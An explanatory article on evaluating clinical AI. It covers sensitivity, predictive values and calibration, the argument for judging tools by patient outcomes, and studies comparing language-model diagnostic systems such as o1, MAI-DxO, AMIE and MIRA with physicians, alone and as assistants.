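# Evaluating clinical AI by patient outcomes or by comparison with clinicians

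## From a model's output to a patient's outcome

Clinical AI means a machine-learning model, including a large language model, whose makers intend its output to affect a patient's care. Radiologists use such models to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, hospitals run them over electronic records to find patients who may be deteriorating, and doctors ask chatbots about diagnosis and treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a Stanford article about the report *The State of Clinical AI*.

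Researchers evaluate clinical AI tools in two main ways. They can give a model and a group of doctors the same cases and compare the scores, or they can test whether patients do better when the tool is part of their care, for instance whether fewer die or they go home sooner. Evidence on these patient outcomes is scarce. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, of which nearly half used questions in the style of medical exams and only 5% used data from real patients.

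The two approaches can give different answers because a model's output doesn't improve anyone's health by itself. The output has to be correct and add to what the clinician already knows. The clinician has to see it in time and act on it, and the action has to work.

### Measures of accuracy

In an invented example, a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous condition. The model flags 80 of those 100, along with 180 of the 900 patients without the condition. Researchers know who has the condition from the reference standard, the best available answer about each case, such as a biopsy result.

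Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. But a clinician looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition. That probability is the positive predictive value, here 80 of 260 flagged patients, or 31%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, here 720 of 740, or 97%.

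Predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. In a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same model flags 8 of them along with 198 patients who don't have it, so about 4% of its flags are right. Partly for this reason, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues at Google and its sister company DeepMind asked researchers to report predictive values in their 2019 paper, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*. Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one dataset to another. Kelly and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity, at one fixed setting, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

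That setting is a threshold. Most models produce a risk score, and someone has to choose the score above which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a condition is rare, the AUROC can make a model look better than it is. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026), a study of antibiotic decisions in children's intensive care, found that models with similar AUROCs could differ considerably on measures that account for how many flags are correct.

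AUROC also depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, but a clinician deciding on treatment often needs to know the size of the risk. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would not change, but a doctor who treats everyone above 10% would no longer treat patients whose real risk is 15%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers have been slower to adopt calibration-based measures than accuracy and AUROC.

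### From a correct flag to a death averted

Suppose that treatment lowers the risk of death from the condition by 5 percentage points. If every one of the 80 correct flags led to a treatment that the patient would otherwise have missed, the model would avert 4 deaths per 1,000 patients. But the clinicians had already recognised 50 of the 80. The flags bring news about the other 30, and the clinicians act on 18 of those. The whole calculation is

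If 100 of every 1,000 patients have a condition and a model flags 80% of them, it flags 80 patients. If clinicians have not already recognised the condition in 37.5% of those patients, the model identifies 30 new cases. If clinicians act on 60% of these, and acting reduces each patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, then 18 patients benefit from the lower risk and 0.9 deaths are averted per 1,000 patients.

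A better model would help less than one might expect. If it flagged all 100 patients, then in the most favourable case the clinicians would have missed all 20 of the extra patients. The model would then flag 50 patients whom the clinicians had missed, the clinicians would act on 30 of those flags, and the hospital would avert 1.5 deaths. The hospital could avert the same number with the old model by persuading its staff to act on all 30 flags for patients they had missed. The figure of 0.9 deaths averted is also gross, since some of the 180 patients whom the model flagged wrongly may get the treatment, with its side effects and no benefit.

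Doctors have run into these losses with ordinary medical tests for decades. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) draws its examples from trials that randomly assign patients to one test or another and follow them through treatment. In one trial, patients with ventilator-associated pneumonia had definitive results 2.8 days sooner on average with a rapid test for antibiotic resistance, and they spent fewer days feverish and on the ventilator. In another, a quick genetic test could tell viral from bacterial chest infections, but doctors did not trust it alone and waited for the slower bacterial results, so treatment began no earlier.

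It is hard to tell whether a model's output gives clinicians new information, because their suspicions leave traces in the records that models learn from. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a blood test, and the order itself then predicts that the patient will get worse. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on this. Its main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers dropped the predictions that came after the first sign of treatment planning, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An updated version's AUROC barely changed under a similar test, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to one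 of 0.80–0.90, so each tool has to be checked separately. Dropping predictions also changes which patients remain in the comparison, so a fall in AUROC cannot be attributed entirely to clinicians having suspected the illness first.

Treatment records also don't establish whether a model changed anything. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate four stages: use of the model, the clinician's decision, the treatment the patient receives and the outcome. They warn that a match between the treatment and the model's recommendation does not show influence, since the clinician might have chosen the same treatment anyway. If clinicians at the invented hospital treat both the 50 patients they had recognised for themselves and the 18 they learned of from the model, an auditor will find that 68 of the 80 correctly flagged patients,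 or 85%, got the recommended treatment, although the model changed the care of only 18.

The same paper points out that two hospitals can follow a model's recommendations equally often and get different results, depending on which recommendations their clinicians override. The figure of 0.9 deaths assumes that the 12 patients whose flags the clinicians did not act on would have gained as much from treatment as the 18 they treated. The true figure is lower if those 12 had the most to gain, and higher if the clinicians had good reason to think treatment would not help them.

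Even when a result arrives in time, clinicians may not act on it. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of positron emission tomography (PET) scans in lung cancer. The scans correctly identified patients whose cancer had spread too far for surgery to help, but just as many patients had their chests opened because surgeons still preferred to confirm the result in the usual way. Even when clinicians do act, their action may not work. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients whose disease has no effective treatment.

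### Four uses and their comparisons

The right comparison for a tool depends on its role. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) describe three roles for a new medical test. It can replace an existing test, come before it to decide who needs it (triage), or come after it as an add-on for some patients. For each role, they compare the diagnostic pathway that includes the new test with the existing pathway. The same principle gives a comparison for each of four uses of clinical AI.

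| Use | What happens | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or treatment, then decides | Similar doctors deciding without the suggestion |
| Alert | Software monitors patients' records and warns staff about one of them | Usual care, including the cases staff would have noticed anyway |
| Sorting cases | Software moves urgent scans up the queue, or takes low-risk ones out of it | The existing queue, counting the patients who wait longer or drop out |
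| Acting alone | Software reads a scan or renews a prescription and no clinician reviews the decision | Whoever would otherwise have decided, or no care where nobody would have |

Advice and alerts together make up decision support, in which the software gives information about a particular patient and the clinician decides what to do. The model's score when tested alone is the wrong measure here, because patients get the decisions of a clinician who has seen the output. With alerts, clinicians providing usual care (the care patients would have received without the tool) already recognize the condition in many patients, as with the 50 in the example.

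Software that sorts patients can be worthwhile even when it is less accurate than the clinicians. Bossuyt and colleagues give the example of the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist that lets doctors skip the X-ray when a fracture is unlikely. The checklist isn't meant to be more accurate than an X-ray. Its value depends on how many fractures it misses and how many X-rays it avoids. Researchers can find the missed fractures by checking only the patients whom the checklist clears but the X-ray does not.

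Comparing software with clinicians comes closest to the real decision when the software acts alone. For a replacement test, Bossuyt and colleagues favour giving both tests to the same patients and checking both against one reference standard, but they prefer a randomised trial when a study must also capture what practitioners do or what happens to patients. The comparison also has to reflect the care patients would otherwise get, so a specialist's accuracy on a good day is the wrong benchmark if patients would have waited months to see one.

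### The case for judging by outcomes

The argument that good tests don't guarantee good care is much older than clinical AI. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) arranged the evidence for scans in six levels: the technical quality of the image, diagnostic accuracy, and the effects on the doctor's thinking, the patient's treatment plan, the patient's outcome, and costs and benefits to society. Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level was "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. In the invented hospital, the 80 flags out of 100 are evidence about accuracy, the 30 patients about whom clinicians learned something are evidence about the doctor's thinking, the 18 extra treatments are evidence about the plan, and the 0.9 deaths are evidence about the outcome.

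Greater accuracy is not always necessary for a new tool to improve health. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that a test may also change health by being safer or quicker, or by altering how patients feel about their illness. In one trial, patients with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than those who only saw a doctor, perhaps because harmless abnormalities on the film gave them a reason to feel ill. A model that is only as accurate as a radiologist could still help patients by shortening a queue.

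Radiologists have since applied the hierarchy to AI. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level for whether the tool works in the particular hospital that wants to use it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used the original six levels to classify the research on 173 AI products licensed for sale in the European Union. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed papers. Of the 421 papers added to an earlier review, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy and about 24% reached a higher level. The 24% includes studies that only compared how radiologists read scans with and without the software, so it overstates the evidence on patient outcomes. The count stops at March 2023, before the large studies of AI in breast screening appeared.

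A second tradition comes from research on the quality of hospitals. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian divided quality into structure, process and outcome. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a paper on quality in epidemiology, describes structure as the conditions of care, such as staff and equipment; process as what happens in care, such as diagnosis and treatment; and outcome as the resulting changes in people's health. A process measure records what clinicians did, such as how soon they gave antibiotics. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of a patient outcome, such as stroke, because they expect it to predict that outcome. Either a process measure or a surrogate endpoint can improve while patients do no better.

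In August 2026, Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, applied Donabedian's scheme to AI. He was responding to an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA that, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), argued that AI working alone is or soon will be better than doctors. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), he writes that most of the supporting studies measure processes such as choosing tests or making diagnoses, often with simulated patients. Hospitals spent decades learning that better scores on measurable processes need not mean better care. Ranji cites a trial of a language model in Kenyan clinics in which written diagnoses and treatment plans improved but the rate of treatment failure did not. He grants that some process measures are strongly linked to outcomes, so researchers need to find out which ones.

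Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto made the general case in "Is AI actually improving healthcare?", published in *Nature Medicine* on April 21, 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argued that most research measures how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, and that funders may reward novelty and high scores over the slower work of testing clinical benefit. They asked for more randomised trials and other prospective studies, evaluation based on outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after a tool goes into use, and stronger standards of reporting and regulation.

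Accuracy studies still have uses. In *AI in Healthcare*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) argues that benchmarks can rule out really bad tools but cannot identify good ones. Accuracy results are sometimes more informative than that. If trials have already shown that a treatment helps the patients an existing test finds, and a new tool finds the same patients at lower cost, another trial may add little. But it is hard to know that they are the same patients. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a mammography model that detects more of the mildest early growths, so more women are treated but few of them live longer as a result.

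Measuring outcomes also has drawbacks. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues say that trials of tests often need to be several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments, because a test changes care for only a few of the people who take it. In the invented hospital, that is 18 patients in 1,000. When such a trial finds no benefit, it is impossible to tell from the result alone whether the tool was useless, the staff ignored it or the trial was too small. They therefore want trials to also record the steps between the test and the patient's outcome. The researchers who ran the lung cancer trial had done this, so they could trace the failure to the surgeons' strong preference for operating on patients at that stage, whatever the scan showed.

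## Studies that set AI against clinicians

In a head-to-head study, researchers give AI and clinicians the same cases separately and compare their scores. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* that researchers test diagnostic computers on difficult written cases. Many of the cases in these studies come from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which doctors work through a puzzling case and then learn the final diagnosis.

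### Building the comparison

Researchers first choose the cases. They could include every patient seen in a month, but when a disease is rare, few of those patients will have it. If 5 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, a radiologist has to read 20,000 women's mammograms to see 100 cancers. So researchers usually assemble a smaller set in which the disease is much more common. For studies of diagnostic reasoning, they often use published cases, which journals choose because they are hard.

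These studies then choose a reference standard. For a suspicious lump it may be a biopsy, and for a clear scan it may be a year or two of follow-up without cancer. General medicine often has no single decisive test, so a panel of doctors reads the full record, including what happened later, and agrees on an answer. Errors in the standard distort the scores of both the AI and the clinicians. If the standard is the diagnosis the treating doctors recorded, an AI or clinician gains a point for repeating their mistake and loses one for spotting it.

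The researchers also decide which clinicians take part and what they may see and use. A radiologist at work has the patient's earlier scans and can show a difficult scan to a colleague. In a study, the radiologist may get only the image, because that is all the model can take. Both then have the same information, but the radiologist has less than usual.

Scoring is simplest when the answer is yes or no. A radiologist who calls each scan normal or abnormal has one sensitivity and one specificity, but a model's vary with the threshold for calling a scan abnormal. Researchers can set that threshold so that the model's specificity equals the radiologist's and then compare sensitivities. A written diagnosis needs a grader, and graders who recognise the model's prose may score it too high or too low. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur,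 Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in *Science*, describes one way to reduce this bias. The team extracted the disease names from each answer, had a language model spell out the abbreviations, and cut every list to five entries before the graders saw it.

Finally, the researchers compare the scores and work out how far chance could explain the difference. Because both sides answer the same cases, only the cases on which their scores differ help show which is better. When Brodeur and colleagues compared two language models on 70 NEJM cases, the models did equally well on 48, the newer one did better on 17 and the older one did better on 5, so the evidence that the newer model was better came from 22 cases. The result also depends partly on which clinicians happen to take part, so a study with two or three of them provides little evidence about the profession.

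### The imaging contests

Studies comparing AI with clinicians multiplied in the late 2010s, when neural networks became good at reading images. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of such networks. Only 14 had tested the network and the professionals on the same images, drawn from outside the data used to develop the network. Across those 14, sensitivity was 87.0% for the networks and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%. The reviewers used the most accurate result from each study, which probably overstates the accuracy of both the networks and the professionals.

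*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined the methods of 81 non-randomised studies. Nine collected their data prospectively, and six ran in a real clinical setting. The median study compared the AI with four experts. The reviewers judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias, yet 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. There was already reason for caution from mammography, where computer-aided detection software had done well in tests but disappointed in routine use.

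### Brodeur and colleagues' six experiments

Language models can take on a larger part of a doctor's work than reading an image. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series, released in late 2024, in six experiments. The first five used written cases and mostly took the doctors' scores from earlier studies of the same material.

In the first, the model read 143 NEJM conference cases and listed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on its list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. Some of these published cases may have been in the model's training data, so the team compared its results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out that memorization modestly raised the earlier score.

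The second experiment presented 20 teaching cases in four stages each, and graders marked how well each answer explained its reasoning. The model earned a perfect mark on 78 of 80 answers. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, earned one on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still in training, on 16 of 72. The graders also counted how many of the diagnoses that doctors must not miss appeared in the first list of possible diagnoses. The model included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly higher than the doctors' median.

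The third and fourth experiments found large gaps but used few cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors with their usual reference sources. On six diagnostic cases, it was 97% against 74%. The estimated advantage on the diagnostic cases was 20.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The fifth experiment compared the model with 553 practitioners who had earlier estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4, and the practitioners' estimates varied much more widely than either model's.

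The sixth experiment used real patients' records. For the 2024 preprint, the team randomly selected 80 patients who had come to the emergency room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and been admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The journal version analyses 76. The researchers copied the contents of each record at three points in time and gave the same text to the model and to two attending physicians in internal medicine, who each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians determined each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and then graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

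| Stage | What the record held | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The nurse's note, vital signs, main complaint | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician | History, examination, laboratory and imaging results, the physician's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

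The percentages are the share of lists that included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, the model's lists met this standard for 51 of the 76 patients and the better physician's for 42. At admission, when the notes were full, the figures were 62 and 60. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, where 76 patients are too few to distinguish a small advantage from none.

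The graders gave the same mark to only 54% of the lists, which is moderate agreement after accounting for chance. The blinding mostly worked. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader was nearly always right when they guessed, so about one list in seven may have contained clues to its source.

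Records from the later stages also include other doctors' reasoning. By admission, they contain the assessment and plan of the team taking over the patient, which often names the suspected disease. The comparison is fair because both sides read the same notes, but the model would not score 81.6% without a clinician's work to build on. This objection applies less to the triage figure, although the triage data also included a presumptive diagnosis.

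### Systems that ask questions and order tests

Doctors gather information about a case in steps, asking questions, choosing tests and deciding when they know enough, and several groups have designed studies around that sequence.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test that turns 304 NEJM cases into a game. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model holding the full case acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because players in early trials could infer from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and found none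 that leaked the diagnosis. A second model marks the final answer from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as correct, and software adds up the cost of the tests.

Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. With OpenAI's o3 model, it solved 80% of the cases at an average cost of $2,397 per case. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience solved 20% at $2,963. Most of the accuracy came from o3, which solved 78.6% without the panel, but at $7,850 per case.

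*Science* published a journal version on October 22, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO now solves 83% of the 304 cases and 80% of a set of more ordinary emergency department cases that Microsoft has added.

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an AI system that talks to patients. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) introduced it with a test modelled on the objective structured clinical examination, in which medical students move between timed stations and interview actors who play patients. Each actor had one text-chat consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. The actors and a group of specialist physicians then rated both. Google has since extended the method to consultations in which patients send photographs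 and documents, in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), and to managing a disease over several visits. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in the disease management study, AMIE matched the doctors on management reasoning overall. It did better than they did at choosing precise treatments and investigations and at following guidelines, according to the same report.

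Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested a system called MIRA inside a copy of an electronic health record. MIRA can take a history, order laboratory work and scans, and write prescriptions. A second AI agent played the patient and could draw only on the real patient's record, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. MIRA's diagnoses matched the recorded ones 88.9% of the time across eight diseases, and the researchers compared it with doctors on 311 of the cases.

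The AMIE and MIRA figures below come from a table accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. The MAI-DxO figures come from EconoTimes.

| Study | Task | Comparator | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur, emergency patients | List diagnoses from the triage record of 76 patients | Two internal medicine physicians | Right or very close: AI 67.1%, doctors 55.3% and 50.0% | Text only, and only patients who were sick enough to admit |
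| MAI-DxO, difficult cases | Ask, test and diagnose in 304 NEJM cases | Individual physicians | Correct: AI 83%, doctors 36% with references and 22% without | Rare and puzzling cases, no specialist teams |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | The same, on more typical cases | Individual physicians | Correct: AI 80%, doctors 47% | Simulated patients and costs |
| AMIE, text chat | Diagnose after interviewing actors in 159 scenarios | 20 primary care doctors | First diagnosis right: AI 78%, doctors 66% | Doctors unused to text chat |
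| AMIE, with images | The same, with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | 19 primary care doctors | Right diagnosis in top three: AI 80%, doctors 68% | No physical examination |
| AMIE, disease management | Plan care over several visits in 100 scenarios | 21 primary care doctors | Appropriate plan at first visit: AI 95%, doctors 72% | No review of the patient's chart |
| MIRA | Work up 311 past emergency cases | 10 physicians in internal medicine, radiology and blood and cancer medicine | Correct: AI 87.8%, doctors 78.1% | Past records, with software playing the patient |

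MIRA also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. This comparison needs a count of unnecessary requests, because ordering more of everything would also raise this percentage.

### How the choice of cases distorts the result

Because predictive values fall as a condition becomes rarer, a case set rich in disease makes positive results look more trustworthy than they will be in practice. On 500 diseased and 500 healthy cases, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% of its positive results are right. In a screening programme of 20,000 people, of whom 0.5%, or 100, have the disease, it raises 90 correct flags and 1,990 false ones, so only 4.3% are right. In general,

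positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% before half the positive results were right.

Prevalence can also change the result of a comparison. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and a doctor has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On a test set where half the cases are diseased, each gets 90% right, so they tie. Among the 20,000 people in the screening programme, the model finds 95 cancers and raises 2,985 false alarms, while the doctor finds 85 cancers and raises 995. Whether finding ten more cancers justifies 1,990 more false alarms depends on what follows a false alarm, and the tie on the balanced set doesn't help answer that.

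The language-model studies also test on unrepresentative patients. NEJM publishes cases because their diagnoses are unusual, so a doctor or model that thinks of rare diseases early does well on them. In a family doctor's office, the same habit would send many people with ordinary headaches for scans. Every patient in the Boston experiment was ill enough to be admitted, while an emergency room also sees people who can safely go home. A system that suspected serious illness in everyone would therefore make few errors on the Boston patients but many on everyone who comes to an emergency room. MIRA's cases came from eight diseases. Microsoft's emergency cases are closer to ordinary patients, and the doctors did far better on them, at 47%, than on the NEJM cases.

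### Written cases and handicapped doctors

In a written case, a clinician has already questioned the patient, noticed signs such as breathlessness and left out what seemed irrelevant. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that results on such cases may overstate how well models perform on messier data. Actors are more like real patients than written cases are, but they play a scenario with a known answer. In the MIRA study, the AI agent playing the patient could give only facts already in the record, whereas real patients may forget to mention a medicine or understate how much they drink.

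The conditions set for the doctors can matter as much as the choice of cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 physicians in Microsoft's 2025 test were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. In the journal version, doctors solved 36% of the difficult cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, so references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap with the AI. Lack of references does not explain the remaining 47 points, but a generalist in practice would have referred many of these patients to a specialist, and no study in the table tested doctors who could do so.

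The doctors compared with AMIE had to consult by text chat, which few doctors normally do. Text chat removes tone of voice and the patient's appearance, and it rewards fast, fluent writing. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* cautions that the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. A later Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), went further by requiring early-career doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to follow the same guardrails as the software. Those guardrails suit a system that must leave decisions to a supervising doctor, but clinicians do not normally work that way.

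Google has since changed its study design to account for the effect of typing. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot of 20 scenarios in which AMIE and doctors each consulted by video, audio and text, so the researchers could separate the effect of the medium from the effect of whether AMIE or a doctor was consulting. In the main study of 100 scenarios, the doctors used video and AMIE used either video or text.

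### Scoring a diagnosis when the decision is something else

An emergency doctor at triage mostly has to decide who is seen first, who needs a bed and what to do in the next ten minutes, but the Boston experiment scored lists of diagnoses. A list with a blood clot in the lung in fifth place scored the same as one with it in first place, and the four wrong entries above it did not lower the score, although each might lead to a test. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept for this reason. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release, because the task involved no real-time decisions or patient management.

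The paper's closest measure to triage is the share of dangerous diagnoses on the first list, and the model had no significant lead on it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a benchmark that tests the safety of models' advice on 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The worst of 31 language models gave potentially severely harmful recommendations in 22.2% of cases. Scores on the benchmark correlated only moderately with scores on tests of medical knowledge.

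Results for the early stage of a case can also look contradictory. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers research by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who found models accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing possibilities. Brodeur and colleagues found the model's biggest lead over doctors at triage, when anyone can only list possibilities. Both findings can be true because the model in Boston also did worse at triage than at admission, but the doctors did even worse than the model at triage.

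### What a higher score is evidence for

These studies establish that language models can diagnose disease from written information at least as accurately as the doctors they were compared with, and often more accurately. The finding holds across several research groups, case collections and kinds of grader. Current systems probably do better, since o1 was already an old model when *Science* published the paper. This is a good reason to try the software under supervision where a patient would otherwise have a tired generalist with the same notes, or nobody.

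A model's higher score than a physician's is only limited evidence that it would help a doctor who is already there, because the totals don't show which cases each got right. At triage in Boston, the model was right for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. If the model solved everything the physician solved and 9 more, a perfect combination of the two would reach 51. If they overlapped on only 21 patients, the model would have solved 30 that the physician missed, the physician 21 that the model missed, and a perfect combination would reach 72. In either case, a doctor who can't tell when the model is right would score lower than the perfect combination. Separate scores don't show how much the two overlapped, and reporting the overlap would not make a study cost more to run.

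The next step is to test the systems with real patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently, EconoTimes reports. Google has already had patients chat with AMIE before urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), doctors filled in 60 surveys about these visits. In 16, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient. Doctors rated the preparation helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

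## Experiments with clinicians using AI

To test whether AI advice improves clinicians' decisions, researchers run reader studies, in which clinicians work through a fixed set of cases with or without AI help. The format comes from radiology, where the cases are scans, but many recent experiments use written cases and a chatbot.

Some reader studies randomly assign each doctor to work with AI or without it. If the study is small, chance can put the better doctors in one group. A crossover study avoids this by having every doctor do some cases with AI and some without. Other researchers ask a doctor for an answer, show the AI's answer and let the doctor revise. This records every change the doctor makes, but doctors may also improve an answer just by looking at the case again.

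McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested a version of Google's AMIE as an assistant and checked for this effect. Twenty doctors read 302 NEJM conference cases, two doctors to a case, and listed possible diagnoses unaided. One doctor then revised their list using search engines and standard references, and the other used those plus AMIE. Doctors using search alone added the right diagnosis in 37 cases and lost it in 12, a net gain of 8 percentage points. Doctors who also had AMIE added it in 73 and lost it in 11, a net gain of about 21 points. Without the search group, all 21 points would have seemed to come from AMIE. The final lists included the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search alone. AMIE's own lists included it in 59.1%, although AMIE had only the text and the doctors could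 also see the images.

### Doctors with chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%.

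*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial rules out a large benefit from that chatbot but not a modest one. The review adds that the trial did not measure why the doctors fell so far short of GPT-4. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested either explanation.

The same group then tested doctors on decisions about treatment and care, which often have no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. After the researchers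 adjusted for length, the advantage shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scoring also gave credit for right answers but did not deduct points for wrong ones.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that the ordinary chat window was part of the problem. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy doctors used this system on the cases from the 2024 trial. The 27 who saw GPT-4's analysis before answering scored 85%. The other 43 answered first and scored 75%, then saw the analysis, revised their answers and scored 82%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group.

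These gains are probably real, but the design makes them hard to measure. The trial had no separate group working without AI, so the 75% is the 43 doctors' own score on their first attempt. They had watched a demonstration of the system and could expect a chance to revise, so they may have taken less care the first time, although their score was close to the 74% that unaided doctors scored in 2024. No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the new workflow from that of a year's extra familiarity with chatbots. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose after the AI's second opinion in 52 cases and fell in 12.

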